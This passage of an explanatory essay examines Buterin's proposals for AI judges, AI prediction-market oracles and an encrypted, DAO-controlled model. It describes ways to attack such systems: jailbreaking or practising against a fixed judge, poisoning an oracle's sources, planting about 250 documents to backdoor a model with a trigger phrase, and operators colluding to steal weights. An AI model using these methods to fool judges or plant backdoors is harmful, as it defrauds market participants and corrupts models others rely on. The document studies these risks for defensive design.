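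Another user suggested letting the AI decide but having a smart contract limit what it may do, much as some wallets require several signatures. This works well against theft. In the translation case, the contract could allow payments only to the client or the translator, and never more than $500, so no jailbreak could send the money elsewhere. The contract can't stop the AI from paying for a bad translation, because it has to allow payment to the translator. For a grant fund, a cap of $5,000 per project would limit the loss from each fraud but encourage people to invent more projects.

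### Who is in charge of the judge

Buterin also questions whether an AI judge would be credibly neutral, even if nobody could trick it. He calls a mechanism credibly neutral if people can see that it doesn't favour anyone in particular. He has four tests for this: the mechanism should not have specific people or outcomes written into it, its code should be open and its operation publicly verifiable, it should be simple, and it should not change often.

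In his February 2025 essay, Buterin argued that a language model fails all four. Training gives it preferences about people and outcomes that nobody chose openly. Releasing its weights doesn't reveal how it reaches a decision. It has billions of parameters. It also goes out of date within months, and whoever chooses its replacement is really in charge.

Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who works with the research lab of the crypto investor a16z, proposes a solution in a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail*. The creator of a prediction market would record the exact model version and prompt on the blockchain before trading starts. Nobody could change the judge during trading, and anyone who disliked it could choose not to trade. Hall accepts that models make mistakes, but argues that a judge with known quirks is acceptable because traders can allow for them.

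For a market that lasts a few weeks, this largely solves the problem of the upgrader, but it also gives an attacker those weeks to practise against a judge that nobody is allowed to repair. Traders can price in a known tendency to read "permanent" strictly, but if only one trader has found a flaw, that trader can use it to take the others' money.

Nathan Schneider, who studies how online communities govern themselves, has become more open to AI despite similar doubts. In *Constitutional agents for online governance*, he says that biases from training threaten a model's neutrality. But he reluctantly sees promise in a bot that runs a community according to a constitution its members write in plain language. Members might be able to overrule the bot by a supermajority vote. He compares this with group chats and forums where one administrator has nearly all the power, and a bot that members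 can overrule may be better than that.

Buterin also conceded in 2024 that social media ranking is already an unaccountable AI judge. It decides which posts millions of people see, and they can't inspect it or appeal. But this example supports his warning, since spammers and advertisers have spent years learning what the algorithms reward. A platform can at least correct its algorithm the next day, but by then a smart contract would already have paid out the money.

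### AI that settles prediction markets

AI judges have been tested most in prediction markets, partly because human judging there has serious problems. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an outcome by putting down a deposit. The proposal stands if nobody disputes it in time. If someone does, UMA's token holders vote, and those with more tokens get more votes.

In June 2026, a market on a peace deal with Iran, with $345 million at stake, was stuck in a dispute. Dina (2026) explains in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the contract required a "permanent" peace and the deal was an interim one. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* cites a May 2026 Wall Street Journal investigation that found nine wallets held almost half the voting power in Polymarket disputes. In more than 300 disputes over the previous year, a voter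 had a bet on the market they were judging.

AI is cheap by comparison and has no bets of its own. Chainlink's *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* reports that, in a company test, a system using GPT-4o settled 89.3% of questions correctly. It scored 99.7% on sport, which has official results to look up, but only 84.3% on politics.

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three models the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. A vote weighted by the models' confidence raised this to only 83.4%, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. Accuracy fell to about 76% when the models debated, because confidently wrong models led others to abandon correct answers.

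All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. That implies an accuracy of only about 71% on the rest. Kota proposes settling the first group automatically and sending the others to people. Dividing the work this way makes sense, though the models were small or old by late 2026 standards and current ones would probably do better.

The hardest cases are those that people already dispute. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket markets using only information from before the final vote. The models matched the ruling of UMA's token holders in 71% to 90% of cases, but a model got credit for matching a ruling even if the token holders had voted in their own interest. The models were also poor at predicting which markets would be disputed. The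 best was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of these tests included anyone trying to fool the judge, so the error rates apply to ordinary questions and honest evidence. The same limit applies to the wallet assistant's 95%.

UMA has been careful about using AI as a judge. It launched the Optimistic Truth Bot in March 2025, and UMA (2025) describes the bot as working alongside the humans who propose outcomes, without settling anything itself. Kota puts its accuracy at about 90% and its cost at half a cent per question. One part of the bot rejects an answer if Polymarket's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite result. This catches faulty data, but a trader rich enough to move the price could also influence the bot.

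Gensyn, which is developing its own AI judge, wants the AI's answer to be independent of who has bet what. This is a narrower idea of neutrality than Buterin's, and it allows a mathematical argument. Let ε be the chance that the AI's answer is wrong, and α the share of token votes needed to overturn it. An attacker needs α of the votes to overturn a correct answer, but only a little more than 1 − α to block the correction of a wrong one. Gensyn defines the system's vulnerability as the larger of

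(1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα.

The vulnerability is smallest when α = 1 − ε. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the best threshold is 95%, and the vulnerability is 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.048. With a simple majority, it would be 0.475, ten times as high.

The weak point is ε. With a 95% threshold, anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes can protect a wrong answer, and one UMA holder reportedly had over 25% when a $7 million market on a Ukrainian minerals deal was settled wrongly. Such a holder couldn't overturn a correct AI, so the obvious attack would be to make the AI wrong, perhaps by planting false reports in the sources it checks. The 5% is only an example, and such attacks could push a real judge's ε well above its test results. Gensyn acknowledges the danger of corrupted sources but leaves a full treatment for later.

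### AI in contract disputes

AI has also begun to judge contract disputes. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the American Arbitration Association recently released an "AI Arbitrator", starting with construction cases decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft and signs the award, so a builder who fooled the model would still have to convince the human.

Crypto companies are trying to build something closer to the judge Buterin warned about. GenLayer runs a blockchain whose contracts can read websites and make subjective decisions, such as whether someone's work is good enough. Several computers run language models and compare their verdicts, which helps only if the models make different mistakes. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that GenLayer and the companies launched a shared standard on 10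 July 2026 for disputes between AI agents over deals they made for their owners. In these disputes, an AI with an interest in the outcome may have written much of the evidence and can test it against a similar model thousands of times before submitting it.

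## AI as objective: building a model that no one company controls

People can learn to fool an AI judge by practising on a similar model. Buterin's most ambitious proposal in 2024 was an AI that nobody, including its trainers, would have a copy of. Multi-party computation would hide the data and the model throughout training and use, and a DAO would decide who may supply data and who may ask questions. He introduced the design as protection for an AI judge, then suggested that it could be worth building for its own sake. Many people want democratic control over the AI systems that society will depend on, and someone who suspects a company of bias might prefer a model that no company can secretly alter.

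### From training data to answer

In the DAO that trains a model on old translation disputes, members vote on who may submit disputes and what evidence each dispute needs, such as a signature from the arbitration service that heard the case. A contributor's software splits the dispute file into random-looking shares and sends one to each of several servers with different owners. The servers train the model together, and each holds only a share of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. When a user submits a translation, their software splits that too. The servers return shares of the answer, which only the user can put together. A smart contract counts the queries and pays contributors out of the fees.

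The servers can do arithmetic on numbers they can't see. Suppose one of the model's weights is 7, server A holds 19 and server B holds −12. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, A computes 57 and B computes −36. Those add up to 21, the right answer, and neither server has learned the weight. (A real system draws its shares at random from a huge fixed range, so that one share alone reveals nothing.)

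Users could still practise attacks on the hidden model by sending it queries, so the DAO has to limit queries as well. Buterin's example was World, then called Worldcoin, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. World uses AI to check that the Orb is scanning a living human and to turn the scan into a short code, which World compares with earlier codes to stop anyone registering twice. Trusted hardware ensures that the models accept only images signed by the Orb's camera, so an attacker can't upload thousands of doctored pictures.

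A one-in-1,000 attack calls for 3,000 attempts, which a computer might make in a few minutes. Making the same attempts in front of an Orb would take 25 hours if each scan takes 30 seconds. The protection is incomplete, because patches and jewellery worn on the face can fool biometric AI through a genuine camera. Buterin hoped that a hidden model, a limit on queries and signed inputs would together make attacks hard enough.

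Translation disputes are harder to protect this way because text has no equivalent of a camera. A signature shows who submitted a translation but not whether they wrote it to fool the model. The DAO could limit each person to ten queries a year, but a fraudster could buy other people's allowances.

### What the cryptography costs

A neural network alternates between multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices, and applying small non-linear steps, which often replace every negative number with zero. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, and checking it takes comparatively little. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead multiply both sides of the claimed equation by the same random list of 1,000 numbers, which takes about three million multiplications and will almost certainly reveal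 a wrong result as a mismatch. Buterin cited a 2013 method, built on more elaborate mathematics, that proves a matrix multiplication with less than four times the computation needed to do it.

The non-linear steps add the most overhead. Proof systems work by adding and multiplying, and neither operation directly tests whether a number is negative. A typical proof has to break the number into binary digits and show that each digit is a 0 or a 1. Multi-party computation has a similar problem. If servers A and B each replace negatives with zero, their shares of 57 and −36 become 57 and 0, which add up to 57 instead of 21. They have to exchange messages to get the right answer without revealing their shares.

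Buterin put the overhead of the best working proof systems at about 200 times the original computation. If matrix multiplication is 99% of that computation and takes 4 times as much work to prove, it accounts for 0.99 × 4, or 3.96, of the 200. The other 1%, the non-linear steps, accounts for the remaining 196.04, so proving those steps takes about 19,600 times as much work as running them. Halving the work of proving the matrix part would reduce the total only to about 198, while halving it for the non-linear part would reduce the total to about 102. This is why Buterin hoped that research on the non-linear steps could greatly reduce the overhead.

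Two days after Buterin's essay, Cathie (2024) replied in *A brief review by former Ethereum Foundation zkML researcher* that the overhead was at least 1,000-fold. One system took about 80 minutes to produce a proof for a tiny language model with a million parameters. Another took 173 seconds on average for a random forest, a much simpler kind of model. Waiting minutes for a wallet to explain a transaction would be impractical.

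Cathie wrote for Hyper Oracle, which recommends an alternative called optimistic machine learning and says it invented the method. An operator runs the model normally and posts the answer, which stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If two parties disagree about a computation with a trillion steps, they compare their results at the halfway point, then halfway through the part where they diverge, and so on. After about 40 rounds they reach a single disputed step, and the blockchain runs only that step.

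Optimistic checking removes nearly all the overhead when nobody objects, but it requires at least one honest party to rerun the work, and answers aren't final until the challenge period ends. The bigger problem for Buterin's design is that challengers need to see the model and the inputs. Cathie concedes that the method lacks privacy on its own and suggests combining it with zero-knowledge proofs, but doubts that hiding a model is worth much, since people can reconstruct most small models from enough answers. Optimistic checking is the better choice for an AI that everyone may inspect, but it can't produce an AI that nobody has a copy of.

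Proofs have become much faster since then. zkLLM reported in 2024 proving a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, and zkGPT reported in 2025 proving a run of GPT-2, a model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. GPT-2 is over 100 times the size of the model that took 80 minutes, though differences in hardware make the comparison rough. A good graphics chip takes less than a second to run the 13-billion-parameter model without a proof, so proving the run probably still took around 1,000 times as long or more.

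Proving one answer is also easier than the rest of Buterin's plan. His DAO would have to hide the model while running it, and PUMA, a multi-party system from 2023, needed about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model. Buterin's laptop now produces 90 tokens a second with a larger one. Training takes far more computation than answering a question. If encryption made it 200 times as expensive, a $10 million training run would cost $2 billion, and a company that trained without encryption could spend the difference on a much better model.

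### Poisoned data and colluding operators

Buterin also worried that there might be no good way to accept data from the public without letting in poisoned data. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase. The number hardly changed across models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest.

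Encryption makes poisoned files harder to find because nobody can read the training data. The DAO could open a random sample to inspectors, but checking 1% of the files would catch two or three of 250 poisoned ones on average. That might be enough if one contributor supplied all 250, because the DAO could then remove that contributor's other files, but it would do little if they came from 250 accounts.

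His remaining worry was collusion. In many multi-party systems, a set number of operators can rebuild the secret by pooling their shares, and Buterin pointed out that bridges, which move money between blockchains, had repeatedly failed this way. In 2022, thieves took more than $600 million from the Ronin bridge after obtaining five of the nine keys that controlled it. One company held four of the nine, so the keys were much less independent than nine separately held keys would have been. Secret copying of a model would be harder to detect than theft from a bridge, because nothing would go missing.

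### What NEAR and Bittensor have built

In 2024, Buterin named the blockchain project NEAR as a team that had made private, decentralized AI a core goal. Its co-founder Illia Polosukhin co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Late in 2024, NEAR announced plans for an open-source model with 1.4 trillion parameters, at an expected cost of $160 million.

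The private AI service that NEAR opened a year later was more modest. It runs existing open-weight models inside trusted execution environments, which hide users' questions from the people who operate the servers. This avoids most of the overhead of multi-party computation, but users have to trust the companies that design the chips. No DAO controls how the models are trained. NEAR chooses which ones to offer, though it can't stop anyone from running the same models elsewhere.

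NEAR's users are therefore about as far behind the leading labs as open-weight models are. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the best open-weight models trail the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, so a service that avoids relying on American AI companies may still depend on Chinese labs for its next model.

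Bittensor, which Buterin mentioned as a contrast, pays people to improve AI without encrypting it. The network consists of contests called subnets, each for a different kind of work. Participants called miners do the work, validators score it, and the network pays both in its own token, TAO. Scores from validators with more TAO behind them count for more, so large holders have the most influence over which work gets rewarded.

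In March 2026, the team behind one Bittensor subnet released Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters that participants trained together over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the system had to reject bad contributions from strangers. This was an advance in open participation, but the team's comparisons put the model at roughly the level of Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023. Bittensor has come closer than NEAR to training a shared model, but its model was years behind those of the leading labs.

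### Who can switch it off

Buterin thought an encrypted AI would have a "natural kill switch", since it can't run if its operators stop cooperating. The DAO could also refuse queries that look malicious. How many operators it takes to stop the model depends on how many it takes to run it. If there are nine and any five can run it, five have to refuse. Any five could also pool their shares and steal it. If running the model takes eight, stealing it also takes eight and any two operators can stop it, but two broken servers would also shut it down.

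The DAO's members could also vote to switch the model off, if the operators obey. But many members would probably earn money from the model, and a vote may take days. In practice, a smaller group often has this power. In July 2024, after thieves took about $8 million of TAO from users' wallets, the foundation that supported Bittensor halted transactions across the network. This was probably sensible, but token holders didn't vote on it.

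Halting Bittensor's payments could not have disabled a model that people had already downloaded, and the DAO's off switch would have the same limit. As Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. A leak has the same effect, and the DAO might never learn of it. Users could also train an imitation on the model's answers, so even keeping the weights perfectly secret would only slow copying. If an open-weight model of similar ability is already available, turning off the DAO's version protects hardly anyone.

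### Proof now, publication later

The 2024 essay also makes a much smaller proposal, which Buterin was fairly confident in. A social media site that uses AI to rank posts could publish the model's hash and a zero-knowledge proof that that model produced the ranking, and promise to release the model after a year. Users could then check that the released model matched the hash and test whether it had, say, favoured one party's posts. Spammers would gain little from studying it, because the site would have moved on to a newer model.

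No DAO has to train a model, and the company can keep its secrets for a year. Proving every ranking on a large site would still be expensive, but the site could prove a random sample if users or an outside body chose which ones. The proof also wouldn't show that the site had given the model every eligible post, so a site could obey the rule and still delete an opponent's posts before ranking began.

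### The argument over Plan C

Much of this design is meant to avoid trusting one company with a powerful model. In November 2026, Buterin argued about that kind of trust with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander had criticised a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". He defines it as the view that safety-minded companies and countries should stop or heavily restrict AI development, and safety-minded employees should quit, even if they expect rivals to carry on (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*).

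Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. According to Mowshowitz, Alexander thinks it probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would have to come from Plan C. Plan C, as Buterin summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, is for safety-minded companies to widen their lead, then pause together just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent. They would work on making one AI safe and release it at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up.

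Buterin based his moral objection on a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing between methods that work better for people who are right, such as reasoned debate, and methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin put Plan C in the second group because any lab that believes it is the good one can use the same argument to speed up. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports his prediction that several labs following the plan would start to treat one another as threats. He also objected that the leading labs' plans for sharing the gains focus on their own countries and give nobody else an enforceable claim.

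In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes part of Alexander's answer. Alexander accepts that the safety-minded companies might fail to agree on a pause, but denies that the better side should then surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs. Pace instead compares the race to a case where drug cartels plan to overthrow Mexico's government and a separate militia plans to do it first, then restore democracy. A government that defeated the cartels would still arrest the militia.

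The analogies differ mainly in whether building the weapon is itself the crime. Ukraine can defend itself without endangering everyone on Earth, while a lab that builds superintelligence may not be able to. But Alexander's practical point still holds. If the careful labs stop and the others don't, the others will build superintelligence. Mowshowitz favours asking people to stop, but he says Alexander's strongest point is the need to prepare in case a pause fails.

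Buterin's alternative includes a "transparent sandbox". EconoTimes reports that it would physically split a model's weights across jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the full set. This resembles the encrypted AI of 2024, except that countries take the place of a DAO's operators. It could need much less computation, because each site could run its part of the model normally. It would still be slow if every token had to travel between continents. With three sites and a tenth of a second for each hop, a user would get about three tokens a second, far below Buterin's minimum of 50.

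Several governments would have to agree to host the pieces, but Plan C is for a world where they can't agree. The sandbox therefore looks more like a way to carry out Alexander's Plan A than a replacement for his fallback, Plan C.

Buterin is also sympathetic to labs that publish their weights. According to EconoTimes, he argues that open weights could reduce the advantage of closed labs and spread defensive tools. A model can't be both split between countries and free to download, so these are opposite ways to prevent concentrated control. The essay's outline may explain why he discusses both, since a separate part covers what he would do if he worried more about superintelligence and open weights. The sandbox seems to belong in that part.

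The two men are closer on open weights than the rest of the argument suggests. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* describes Alexander as neutral. He doubts that open models will last but sees no need to ban them now, partly because the best closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years. Open models are already available to anyone who wants less concentrated control, while the encrypted AI and the sandbox are still proposals.

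### If AI weakens the cryptography

Even if the DAO's operators are honest, AI might help an attacker break the cryptography the DAO relies on. Buterin warned in October that advances in AI could weaken the systems that protect digital assets, private messages and blockchains (Ishtiaque, 2026, *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns*). In December, he thought that AI was unlikely to break existing algorithms completely, but that some would need longer keys and stronger settings, which would reduce performance (EconoTimes, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin Warns AI May Weaken Some Cryptographic Systems*).

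US security agencies and eight technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, were already urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses mathematical problems that quantum computers are not expected to solve. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites their joint statements from that month.

Stronger cryptographic settings would add to an encrypted AI's overhead, which is already too high. If they made proofs 50% slower, an overhead of 200 times would become 300 times. A complete break in the cryptography would do more damage in some parts of the design than in others. Someone who could forge the Orb's signatures could send World's models unlimited doctored images, and someone who could forge proofs could run a different model from the one they promised. In both cases, engineers could replace the broken method and continue.

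No one could take back stolen weights. Splitting 7 into secret shares of 19 and −12 doesn't rely on a hard mathematical problem, so no algorithm can recover the 7 from one share alone. But shares usually travel between computers over encrypted connections that do rely on such a problem. An attacker who records enough of that traffic now could decrypt it in ten years and rebuild the model and the private data behind it. Delayed publication carries much less of this risk, because the site intends to release its model anyway and the hash and proof mainly have to stay reliable for a year.
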